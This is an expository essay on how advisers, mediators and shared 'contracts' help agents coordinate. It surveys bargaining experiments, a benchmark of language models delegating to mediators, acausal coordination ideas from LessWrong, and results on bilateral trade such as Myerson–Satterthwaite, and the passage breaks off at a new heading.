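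Two participants had to divide a resource, and each knew privately whether they were strong or weak. As an illustration, they might share 100 if they agreed, but fighting would shrink the total to 70. A strong side would take all 70 from a weak one, while two equal sides would split it. Participants could report their strength to a mediator truthfully, lie or say nothing. The mediator then recommended a 50–50 or 70–30 division, or refused to mediate. The participants fought if the mediator refused or if either side rejected the recommendation.

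Participants were significantly more honest with the mediator than those in another treatment were when they sent messages directly to each other. In particular, they were more willing to admit weakness. But they fought just as often.

One reason is that the mediator's best method depends on keeping a strong side unsure whether its opponent is strong or weak. With the numbers above, a strong side that is offered 50 would get 70 by fighting a weak opponent but only 35 by fighting a strong one. It should accept only if it thinks the opponent is at least 4/7 (about 57 per cent) likely to be strong. A mediator can offer 50 in a mix of cases that keeps this likelihood just high enough for a strong side to accept. But if a few weak participants pretend to be strong, the likelihood falls below 57 per cent and strong participants should start rejecting the offer, so a small amount of lying can cause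 a lot of conflict.

Casella and colleagues found two other causes. The game had several equilibria, some much less peaceful than others, and participants also made mistakes that barely reduced their own payoffs but led to many more fights. Their results suggest that two agents who choose an adviser in advance should prefer one whose method still works when people are slightly dishonest or careless, even if another method is better in theory.

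A mediator may help more when it doesn't need any reports. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* that when two players made their own demands, they were more likely to fight if one was much stronger. When an outside mediator proposed a division instead, the likelihood of conflict didn't depend on the balance of power.

### Language models that delegate to a mediator

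The language-model experiments in *CoopEval* tested delegation, not advice. Tewolde and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits all of them.

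Each agent first proposed a mediator by writing down how the mediator would act for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. The agents then voted, and each could approve as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties settled at random. Finally, each agent either delegated to the winning mediator or chose its own move.

Without a mediator, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its games outside the public goods game. The next table gives each model's average score across the four games, on the scale used earlier, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

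| Model | No mediator | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 |

When the agents voted, at least one proposed mediator won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time in most of the games, though agreement was less common in the public goods game. Some of the proposed mediators were badly designed, especially for the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game.

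In some cases where GPT-4o failed to delegate, it had identified delegating as the best option in its written reasoning but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that scored better became more common. The average score with a mediator rose from 0.70 to 1.00 because the population came to consist of models that delegated. This selection doesn't help two agents who meet only once.

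Delegation removes most of the need to trust the adviser. Each agent could read the mediator's full plan before the game, and the mediator carried it out automatically. The agents had to check whether the plan was good, but not whether the mediator was honest or secretly favoured someone. An engineer who only gives advice can't offer the villages this assurance.

### Choosing an adviser without communicating

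All the experiments on public and private recommendations tested whether people follow an adviser that the researchers had chosen for them. They don't show whether two people could have chosen the same adviser themselves. The agents in *CoopEval* chose their mediator, but they exchanged written proposals and votes first. The arbitrator experiments by de Clippel and colleagues also let the parties choose, but from a common list and through a procedure that combined their choices. None of these studies had two people each pick an adviser separately, without communicating, and then act on the advice.

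It can matter a lot that both players follow the same adviser. Kuang and colleagues asked six students to serve as neutral advisers, and four recommended *b* while two recommended *a*. Both players in a pair received the same student's advice, and 95 per cent of those advised to choose *a* did so. If each player had separately picked one of the six students at random, the two would have received conflicting advice 44 per cent of the time, and they would have failed to match if both had followed it.

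Researchers could directly test how people choose an adviser by giving two players the same sealed recommendations, each from a different named person, and letting each player open only one. If these players chose the same plan more often than players without advice, that would be evidence that people find it easier to agree on whom to ask than on what to do.

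## Following an adviser that both agents compute for themselves

Suppose a flood cuts the two villages off from each other and from the engineer. Each can still try to work out what she would have told them both to do, and then do its own part. This is acausal coordination, in which agents who cannot affect or signal each other rely on reasoning about what the other will do. Most discussion of it has taken place on internet forums, and much of it concerns stranger cases, such as civilisations too far apart to exchange signals.

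### Modelling the other agent

*Acausal Trade*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual account. Each agent predicts what the other wants and provides it, expecting the same in return. For example, one agent's goals might mostly require time and the other's mostly space. If each has plenty of what the other needs, both gain by working toward each other's goals. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, as long as each has reason to think such an agent is likely to exist. An agent might predict the other by knowing how it works, by assuming that the two think alike, or by simulating it.

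An agent could try to cheat by letting the other cooperate and doing nothing in return. The usual answer is that the other agent, if it predicts well enough, would foresee this and not cooperate. So the arrangement depends on how well the agents predict each other.

Predictions of this kind can easily become circular, because what each agent does depends on what the other will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that avoid this problem by sometimes acting without predicting the other's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that Oesterheld designed in 2019 cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1/10. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, one simulation starts another, but after nine simulations on average, one program cooperates outright and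 the rest copy it. A program that always defected against this one would get 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4, compared with 3 for cooperating.

With three players, each simulation would start 1.8 more on average, and the simulations might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of simulation they run. The programs can then sustain essentially the same results as Tennenholtz's programs, which had to match character for character. Without shared random numbers, no programs that rely on simulation can sustain all the results that Tennenholtz's can.

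Even programs like these have to be able to run each other. A village can't simulate every household in its neighbour.

### Consulting a simpler computation

Vladimir Nesov proposed an alternative in a series of forum comments. Instead of modelling each other, agents P and Q both consult a third computation, R. Nesov calls R a contract, or an adjudicator if it is itself an agent. The arrangement has four steps:

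1. P and Q settle on the same R. It can be much simpler than either of them, so each can know R well while knowing little about the other.
2. Each gives R influence over some part of its behaviour, before working out what R will conclude.
3. R considers the situations its followers might be in and chooses a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each situation. It takes into account that it acts through all of its followers at once.
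4. P and Q each run R, look up the action for their own situation and take it.

For the villages, R could be an imaginary engineer who understands flood banks but knows nothing about either village except which is upstream. Suppose the repair needs earth from one village and stone from the other. A village that tried to predict its neighbour would have to guess what the neighbour expected it to bring. The engineer chooses both loads in a single decision, for example earth from the upstream village and stone from the downstream one.

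The villages don't have to share a way of making decisions. In Nesov's account, agents build an adjudicator from whatever common knowledge they have of each other, which may be very little. He counts laws, social norms and moral principles as contracts too. Each governs only a narrow part of what people do, but does so in the same way for many people.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player holds the other's move fixed and so prefers to defect. R instead compares telling both to cooperate, which gives each 3, with telling both to defect, which gives each 1, so it recommends cooperating.

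But R may have less influence than it assumes. Unlike the mediator that agents could delegate to, R can't detect whether the other agent is taking part, so an agent gets 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it is the only one following R.

Another forum writer doubted that the proposal could prevent coordination failures in general, but thought it might help agents who were already well disposed to each other start coordinating. Nesov agreed that the central question was how agents first establish a contract. He thought an adjudicator's particular advantage was that it could keep them coordinated afterwards.

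### What happens to private advice

When both agents compute the adviser for themselves, each can work out the other's instructions as easily as its own. The adviser therefore cannot keep one agent's instructions from the other, as it could if it spoke to each separately.

In Aumann's scheme for Chicken, a third of the time the adviser tells both agents to yield. An agent told to yield obeys because the other may have been told to hold course. But if it can compute the other's advice and finds that both were told to yield, it gets 5 by holding course and only 4 by obeying.

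Both agents would be better off if neither looked at the other's advice, but they can't easily rely on that. The table gives their average payoffs under Aumann's scheme, assuming that an agent that looks will hold course when both were told to yield and will otherwise obey.

| Looking at the other's advice | Second agent doesn't look | Second agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent doesn't look** | 3.33, 3.33 | 2.33, 3.67 |
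| **First agent looks** | 3.67, 2.33 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each agent would like to be the only one that looks, but if both look, they do worse than if neither does. The encryption that Dodis and colleagues used to hide the moves doesn't help here because it requires the agents to exchange messages.

Agents that take each other's actions as given will therefore follow computed advice only if following it is still each agent's best choice when both can see all of it. The recommended moves must form a Nash equilibrium every time, so R can only choose one equilibrium or pick randomly among several. In Chicken, the two agents' payoffs add up to 6 when one yields and the other holds course, and to 5 in the equilibrium where both choose at random. If both get the same average payoff, it can be at most 3, compared with 10/3 under private advice. This conclusion is an inference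 from Nesov's proposal and Aumann's theory. It matches Bárány's limit for two agents who only talk to each other.

### Drawing lots without meeting

To average 3 each in Chicken, the agents also need a coin toss that they both see. If each runs R with its own coin, they are choosing independently again, and each averages only 2.5.

*Acausal Trade* describes a game by Douglas Hofstadter in which each of twenty players may ask for a billion dollars, but gets it only if nobody else asks. Players who can't communicate, and who all reason alike, do best if each asks with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one asks. If they had numbered seats and could all see the same lottery draw, they could win the prize every time by using the draw to choose who asks.

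The villages could use the height of the river at noon, for instance, if both can measure it and interpret it the same way. Agents with nothing to observe in common might use, say, a distant digit of π. But anyone can compute such digits in advance, so an agent may look for one that favours it.

Mikhail Samin asked in *Can agents coordinate on randomness without outside sources* (2024) whether two agents who can read each other's code could produce a random bit that neither could rig. He suspected not. One reply suggested that each agent pick a digit of some number without knowing what that digit is. The agents would then combine the two digits and check each other's code for cheating. The objection was that an agent's designer could have tried several versions of it beforehand and kept one that wins. Trying only ten versions would produce a winner 99.9 per cent of the time, and nothing in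 the agent's code would reveal this.

This difficulty helps explain Nesov's second step. If R's coin toss is a fixed fact of mathematics, the losing agent can work out before accepting R that it will lose, and then look for a different R. Agents who give R influence before they know the result avoid this problem, but each has to trust that the other hasn't worked it out first.

### Obedience as evidence

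So far, each agent has assumed that its own choice can't change the other's action. Under some theories of rational choice, agents reason differently. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two artificial agents that run identical code. Neither can influence the other, but they will almost certainly act the same way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would indicate about the world, so both should cooperate. Both should also cooperate under functional decision theory, which treats their choices as two results of the same procedure.

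A follower of R can apply the same reasoning to its own obedience. Let *p* be the chance that the other agent obeys if this one does, and *q* the chance that it obeys if this one doesn't. When R recommends cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, obeying is worth 3*p* on average and disobeying is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, obeying is worth 2.7 and disobeying 1.4, so this agent should obey. If the two agents' choices are unconnected, *p* equals *q* and disobeying is always better, as in the ordinary analysis. If *q* is 1 − *p*, the other agent is equally likely to match either choice, and this agent should obey when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

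In Chicken, a weaker connection is enough. If R tells both agents to yield, obeying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* and disobeying is worth 5*q*. With *q* again equal to 1 − *p*, obeying is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. Agents connected in this way don't need private advice, because R can tell them both to yield every time, and each gets 4 if both always obey.

An adviser may also help dissimilar agents see their choices as connected. The upstream village's decision to bring earth is poor evidence that its neighbour will bring stone. But both villages must also decide whether to obey R, and if they make that decision in similar ways, one village's obedience is evidence of the other's, even though they have different jobs. This is an inference from Treutlein's reasoning and Nesov's proposal.

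According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), Spohn introduced a formal version of this reasoning in 2003 to explain how cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational. In a dependency equilibrium, the agents share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and each chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given what that action indicates about the other's. If they believe that they will almost certainly make the same choice, each expects a payoff of about 3 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so both cooperate.

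Treutlein shows that if the agents' actions are independent, a dependency equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. He also proves that any outcome that makes someone better off than in a Nash equilibrium, and no one worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. The agents therefore have many possible agreements and would still need R to pick one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* connects Spohn's concept with Aumann's.

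The 2025 paper proves that every dependency equilibrium is a special case of a broader kind of equilibrium, in which the agents also have a correlation device such as Aumann's adviser.

### Obedience by proof

Agents might also connect their choices by logic. Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on how programs reason about one another, argues that agents can justify cooperating by writing proofs about each other, which takes far less computing than nested simulations. He points to a result called Payor's Lemma. To apply it to the villages, let X be the statement "both villages follow R", and let Y be the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". Each village adopts the rule that it will follow R if there is a proof of Y. The argument then takes six steps:

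1. If X is true, Y is automatically true as well.
2. So anyone with a proof of X could turn it into a proof of Y.
3. If there is a proof of Y, both villages follow R, because that is their rule, and so X is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if there is a proof of X, then X is true. This is Y.
5. There is therefore a proof of Y, namely the steps so far.
6. By their rule, both villages follow R.

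The argument isn't circular, but step 3 assumes that each village knows the other has adopted the rule. Cooper and colleagues point out a practical problem with cooperation by proof. If the other agent is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do.

### Doubts about the connection

Someone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter will reject the evidential argument, because cooperating may be evidence that the other agent will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the other agent to do so.

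Even agents who accept the argument may disagree about how strong the connection is. Suppose one agent estimates *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, so it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other agent estimates *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, it expects a payoff of 2.4 from obeying and 3 from disobeying, so it defects and the first agent gets 0.

One argument on the forums is that experience may never correct such disagreements. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to cooperate but decides against it because, from what she knows of Bob, she expects him to react badly. In fact, Bob would have cooperated in return. Because Alice never commits, neither of them finds out that she was wrong, and they could keep missing the same opportunity. They might agree about every fact that either can check and still disagree about what would have followed from choices nobody made. They could uncover these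 mistakes by occasionally trying an option at random, but this might also disrupt cooperation that was already working.

### Large agents and small contracts

In another forum discussion, a critic asked Nesov why a powerful agent would keep to a contract. The critic imagined two agents, each able to make twice as much of what the other wants as the other could make for itself. If they trade, each gets 1. If neither trades, each gets 0.5, and an agent that works for itself while the other works for it gets 1.5. Let *p* now be the chance that the other does its part if the agent trades, and *q* the chance that it does so if the agent refuses. Trading is then worth *p* and refusing is worth 0.5 + *q*, so an agent should trade only if doing so raises the chance that the other trades by more than a half. The critic couldn't see how an agent could establish this, especially when the other has reason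 to mislead it.

Nesov answered that large agents should coordinate through small contracts that both can understand. The critic objected that a contract would be no easier to trust than the large agent that set it up. Nesov replied that a computation's result doesn't depend on who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum. A large agent can decide how much influence to give a contract but not its result.

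The critic still wanted to know why the large agent wouldn't ignore the contract, in which case anyone who followed it would have wasted resources. Agents who never make contact can't check what the other has signed or sent, as they could if they dealt with each other directly. In Nesov's view, the contract has to deal with this problem, not the individual follower. It has to take into account the whole class of agents who might consult it, but it doesn't need detailed information about any of them. An assurance contract, for example, takes effect only if enough others join, so it would need an estimate of how many followers there are, but not who they are. The critic found this too abstract and asked for specific cases in which it worked.

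In the earlier example of the villages, a village should take part in the repair if the chance of a match is above 1/3. If R can work out that more than a third of villages in this position would read its advice correctly and follow it, it can recommend the repair, and each village then has good reason to take part.

Nesov's reply is less convincing for the critic's own example. Even if an agent knows that 90 per cent of agents keep to the contract, it expects 0.9 from trading and 1.4 from refusing. It has reason to trade only if its choice is connected to the other agent's, so the doubts about that connection still apply. Agents can therefore use a small contract to decide what to do without fully understanding each other, but in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma they still need to understand each other well enough to judge whether the other will follow it.

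### Advisers that strangers could find

The two villages can imagine their engineer because they both knew her. Agents with no shared history would have to find R by reasoning alone. Nesov suggests they might look among simple computations, using an algorithmic prior, which is a rule that gives simpler programs more weight. Under a common version, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 30-bit one. If two agents search in the same order, they may find the same R.

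But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and strangers may use different languages. The simplest programs will also be too simple to give useful advice, because R has to reason about many possible situations in enough detail to coordinate its followers. Each follower also has to be able to carry out that reasoning. Nesov doesn't expect agents to settle on a single contract, and thinks they would give some influence to many.

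In 2023 Critch proposed an approach based on norms, which he calls acausal normalcy. He argues that a civilisation should ask what a wide range of civilisations would find acceptable, since many of them could then reward it at once. He advises against concentrating on trade with one imagined partner, whose wishes may be peculiar and hard to predict. He thinks moral philosophers already do something like this when they ask what people in general should do.

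His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. He thinks "get my consent before entering my home" is more likely to be universal than "keep up with each season's fashions", because any living thing needs some boundary to exist. Still, people break such norms constantly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them.

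### Schelling goodness

Critch developed a related idea in February 2026 in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He asks what answer a population would most often give to a question if its members answered separately and all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. When the question is whether something is good or bad, and the population includes every kind of successful civilisation, he calls that most common answer the cosmic Schelling answer.

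Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. A short argument against stealing is that any civilisation needs fairly stable control of resources to plan. He thinks an argument that stealing is good would need contrived circumstances. Anyone who thinks about the question can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the obvious answer for people who are trying to agree.

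Critch also argues that agreement gets easier as more people take part. Suppose ten strangers join the two people trying to meet in Paris, and everyone wants to be where the largest group gathers. The most popular place in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice, so people become more confident and more willing to make the trip. Knowing that the others are more willing to go makes each person more confident still. This requires a reasonably clear favourite to start with, such as the Eiffel Tower. Critch has tried such questions on groups of strangers, but he doesn't report figures.

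Schelling goodness concerns moral verdicts, so applying it to the choice of an adviser is a further step. His question has two possible answers, so two people who answered by tossing coins would agree half the time, but strangers looking for an adviser have no list to choose from. A verdict on stealing also doesn't determine which village should bring the stone. At most, it might help strangers rule out some advisers, such as one that told them to rob each other.

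People can also recognise an answer without acting on it. Critch has known communities where everyone would have said that "premarital sex is bad" was the expected answer, although most people were having premarital sex. Two agents could likewise agree on what R recommends and both ignore it.

Simple arguments can also mislead. In one of Critch's examples, 10 per cent of a population answers "good" and 20 per cent answers "bad", both for simple reasons, while the other 70 per cent answers "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who understood only the simple reasons would guess "bad", although 80 per cent answer "good". Similarly, if two agents differ greatly in ability, the weaker one may settle on an adviser that the stronger one has already found a reason to reject.

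### Whose question, and which population?

One commenter objected that the answer depends on how Critch words the question. A civilisation that steals only from outsiders might find it more natural to ask about insiders and outsiders separately than about stealing in general, and it might then expect everyone to agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that groups are also members of larger systems, which do better when their members trade instead of robbing each other. He conceded that the answer might be "outsiders" if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders.

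Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether all civilisations would see stealing as a moral issue. When he uses AI agents to write software, he often shuts one down and takes back its resources. A civilisation made up entirely of agents serving one central intelligence might do this all the time, and either approve of stealing or never consider it in moral terms. Critch responded that if someone overrides an agent at more than half of its steps, it makes more sense to count the two as a single agent. Dai thought this missed his main point, which was that stealing may be a prominent question only for beings like humans. He saw no reason to assume that other civilisations would be trying to agree on the same question.

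Critch answered that he had arrived at the idea of stealing by studying the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, not by starting from human concerns. He also said the shared question was part of the thought experiment, and he wasn't claiming that real civilisations were trying to answer it. That defends his definition, but two strangers who need an adviser must actually ask the same question.

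The population can matter a lot even on Earth. In another comment, a lifelong Parisian said his first thought for a meeting place was the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. When he tried the question on Google's Gemini model, its answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Critch agreed that people belong to several populations at once, and thought much of the hard work of moral reasoning lay in balancing their different answers.

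Critch has also suggested a way for agents to narrow their differences over which population to imagine. Each agent starts with its own idea of the full range of possible minds, considers what range those minds would imagine, averages the results, and repeats. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would survive this process from any starting point chosen in good faith, but he calls this speculation. He hasn't shown that agents with different starting points would end up imagining the same population. If they didn't, they could each correctly identify the obvious adviser for their own population and still follow different advice.

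## Bargaining when neither side knows the other's stakes

Even if two agents agree to follow the same adviser, one of them may want to back out after hearing the advice. Suppose the villages can rebuild the flood bank in only two ways. Either plan is worth 10 in total, but one gives 8 to the upstream village and 2 to the downstream village, and the other does the reverse. If they don't cooperate, each patches its own stretch and gets 3. Game theorists call these payoffs the disagreement point. If the engineer is equally likely to choose either plan, each village expects 5 from following her, so both should agree to follow her.

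Once the adviser announces her choice, the losing village gets 2 by obeying and 3 by leaving. In Chicken, the loser of a coin toss still does best to yield, but here the loser gains by leaving even if it is certain the winner will obey. If the villages are free to leave after hearing the advice, one of them always will, and each ends up with 3.

The villages therefore need a commitment that still holds after the announcement. If each leaves a deposit with the engineer, a deposit above 1 is enough, because the loser could gain at most 1 by leaving. The winner could instead pay the loser to stay. The winner would lose 5 if the deal collapsed, so it should be willing to pay up to 5, but the villages would then have to bargain over a payment between 1 and 5.

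Possible future floods could also give the loser a reason to stay. Suppose each flood is followed by another with probability δ, and the villages never cooperate again once either has left. If the loser stays, it gets 2 now and expects 5 from each later flood. If it leaves, it gets 3 now and 3 from each later flood. Staying is at least as good if δ is 1/3 or more.

These calculations use payoffs that already reflect how each village feels about risk. If the figures are sums of money, a cautious village may value an even chance of 8 or 2 at less than 5. A village that values money at its square root should still agree, because the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain 4.5. A village cautious enough to value a sum *x* at −1/*x*² should refuse, because the gamble is worth only about 2.74 to it. After the announcement, the choice is between 2 and 3 with no risk involved, so caution makes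 no difference. Cautious villages therefore need the same deposit as bold ones, but have less reason to sign up.

### When the adviser has to ask

So far, the engineer has known what each plan is worth to each village. If she has to ask, they may mislead her. Suppose the upstream village has a spare load of stone that the downstream village could use. The stone is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and each village knows only its own. If *b* is greater than *s*, both gain from a sale at any price in between, and their combined gain is *b* − *s*. If they could always make such sales, they would trade half the time and gain an average of 1/3 when they did, so their expected combined gain would be 1/6.

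The engineer might ask each village for its value and set the price halfway between the two. But the seller can push the price up by overstating its value, and the buyer can push it down by understating. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *s* reports 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* reports 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the stone is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller reports about 0.52 and the buyer about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both.

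Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile sale if each side must be willing to take part once it knows its own value but not the other's, and nobody outside the bargain may add money. The proof assumes that each side does whatever serves it best, given how it expects the other to behave. It also assumes that the two ranges of values overlap and that every value within them is possible. Because of the revelation principle, the theorem covers every form of bargaining, with or without an adviser.

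The engineer could get honest answers if she had money to spend. Whenever *b* is greater than *s*, she could charge the buyer *s* and pay the seller *b*. Neither village's report would then affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. But she would have to make up the difference, which averages 1/6, the same as the whole expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can secure every worthwhile sale with a smaller subsidy.

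Without a subsidy, the villages have to give up some sales that would gain them only a little. Under any procedure that meets the conditions, the two values must differ by at least 1/2 on average when the villages trade, but if every worthwhile sale took place, the average difference would be only 1/3. The best procedure leads to a sale only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. The halfway price leads to the same sales even though both villages misreport, so the engineer can't improve on it in this case.

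She could also simply post a price of 1/2 and let the villages trade if both agree. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, compare the results:

| Procedure | When the villages trade | Chance of a sale | Average gain per sale | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | *b* is above *s* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6, or about 0.167 |
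| Best procedure without a subsidy | *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64, or about 0.141 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | *s* is below 1/2 and *b* is above it | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8, or 0.125 |

The posted price secures 75 per cent of the full gain, compared with about 84 per cent for the best procedure, but it is much simpler. Each village sends only one bit, yes or no, and answering honestly is best for it whatever the other does. Under the halfway price, each has to guess how the other will shade its report. Kang and Vondrák also prove that if both values come from the same distribution, the best price to post is its average, which secures at least half of the full gain whatever the distribution.

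A posted price also suits agents who can only imagine their adviser. An imagined engineer can't hear either village's report, but if both villages know the range of likely values, they can work out the price she would have named. They still need a way to show they agree to it, such as turning up at the same place with the stone and the money.

The theorem has exceptions. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A sale is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a posted price of 2 always produces that sale.

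The villages can also secure the full gain if they commit before they know their own values. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a way to do this without a subsidy. In a version worked out for the stone, the villages report their values, the stone goes to whichever reports more, and the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (*b* − *s*)(*b* + *s*)/2 whether or not the stone changes hands. A buyer with value *b* that reports *r* gets the stone with probability *r*, and its report adds *r*²/2 to what it pays. Apart from amounts it can't affect, it therefore gains *br* − *r*²/2, which is greatest when *r* equals *b*. For similar reasons, the seller also does best by reporting its true value.

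Each village expects to gain 1/12 when it signs. But once the villages learn their values, a buyer that values the stone at less than about 0.41 expects to lose by taking part, and so does a seller that values it at more than about 0.59. As with the two plans for the flood bank, the villages do best if they agree before they learn their values and can't leave later.

### Advisers who can't turn down a good deal

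The best procedure requires the engineer to refuse some sales that she knows would help both villages. *Mediators and Bilateral Trade* (Pauzner and Eilat, 2015) gives the example of a buyer who values an object at 0.7 and a seller who values it at 0.6. A mediator who wants the two to gain as much as possible will be tempted to let them trade. If they expect this, the threat of refusal no longer discourages them from misreporting their values.

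In Eilat and Pauzner's later paper, *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (2021), the mediator gets around this partly by learning less. If she asks each side only whether its value is high or low, she can't tell which of the refused sales would have been worthwhile, but she also has too little information to make good decisions. In general, such a mediator does worse than the best procedure and at least as well as the best posted price. When the values are uniformly distributed, as they are for the stone, she does no better than a posted price.

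The villages could get the same result without her, by a convention of trading only at that price. If they want an adviser to handle their reports, they may do better with one that can't relent, such as a machine that follows fixed rules. The parties can quit before Eilat and Pauzner's mediator decides but not afterwards, so she has some power over them. Their main result also assumes a single round of messages. In the 2015 draft, several rounds would not help in the uniform case either, but that result depends on a restriction on how the parties could communicate.

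Sometimes a mediator who can commit still learns nothing useful. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study players who each choose how much of something to do, and who want to do more of it when the others do. Each player reports their private information to a mediator, who then privately recommends an action to each. The mediator can't move money between players or punish anyone. Dai and Merotto prove that if the players who want to do more also benefit less from others doing more, no mediator can improve on silence, however the players' private information is distributed.

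The main example is a group of firms that set prices for competing products. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price, but it gains less than other firms do when its rivals raise their prices, because it makes less on each sale. So if the firms' private information is about their costs, a mediator can't get them to report it truthfully in any way that changes their prices. If the private information is about demand, a firm that expects strong demand wants to charge more and also gains more when its rivals charge more. A mediator can then help, provided the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

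The mediator in this second case rewards a report of weak demand with information. If every firm reports demand below some cutoff, she sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports strong demand learns nothing extra, but leads its rivals to charge more on average. A firm whose demand really is weak can prefer the information to its rivals' higher prices, so it has a reason to be honest. No firm is worse off than it would be without the mediator, but customers may be. Dai and Merotto note that regulators worry about such intermediaries.

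In one model, firms limited to public statements sometimes cannot share any useful information about demand, even though a mediator could help them. Before turning to a mediator, agents should consider whether the side most eager to act is also the side that gains most when the other acts.

### Which division to recommend

Even an adviser who knows both sides' stakes has to decide how to divide the gains. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what that side would get without a deal. If the villages are sharing 10 and would get 3 and 1 without a deal, they have 6 to gain between them. The product is greatest when each gains 3, so the first village gets 6 and the second gets 4. A village can therefore gain by overstating what it would get without a deal. If the adviser believes it,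 each extra unit it claims raises its share by half a unit.

A rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. Suppose the villages are sharing ten loads of stone and get nothing if they disagree. Each load is worth 1 to whoever receives it, but the downstream village can't use more than five.

| Rule | Upstream village | Downstream village | Product of gains |
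|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | about 22.2 |

The Nash solution would also be 5 each if the downstream village could use all ten loads, because the limit only removes options that the rule wouldn't select. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the upstream village gets twice as much because it could have used twice as much. Both rules are reasonable, but if each village picked one separately, their claims might add up to more than ten loads.

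Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a focal point for agents who never communicate. Each would have to find a rule by thinking about what a good one should be like, so a rule is more likely to stand out if it follows from a few plausible requirements. It should leave nobody worse off than having no deal, waste nothing, and treat the players alike. It also shouldn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs, since strangers may have no unit in common. The Nash solution meets this last requirement because doubling one side's units doubles every product of gains, so the same agreement still has the highest.

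Several rules meet these requirements, so a fifth is needed to single out the Nash solution. One version of the fifth is that removing options the rule wouldn't have picked shouldn't change the answer, as in the example of the ten loads. Treutlein also cites models in which two impatient players take turns making offers and end up close to the Nash solution when the risk of a breakdown is small. Since economists have already found this rule, he thinks other reasoners are more likely to find it too.

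He rejects the simpler idea of rescaling everyone's payoffs to vary by the same amount and then maximising the total. In his example, two players would each get 0 by ignoring each other, and another available outcome gives them −1 and 3. Their payoffs already vary equally, so an adviser who maximised the total would recommend that outcome, leaving the first player worse off than if they had ignored each other.

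Treutlein describes his case as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a proof. Agents who agree on the Nash solution may also disagree about the disagreement point, especially if they never bargain. That point could be the outcome if each ignored the other, or the outcome if each carried out the threats it would make to strengthen its position. Using threats can leave an agent worse off than if the two had ignored each other.

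### When two sides disagree about what is fair

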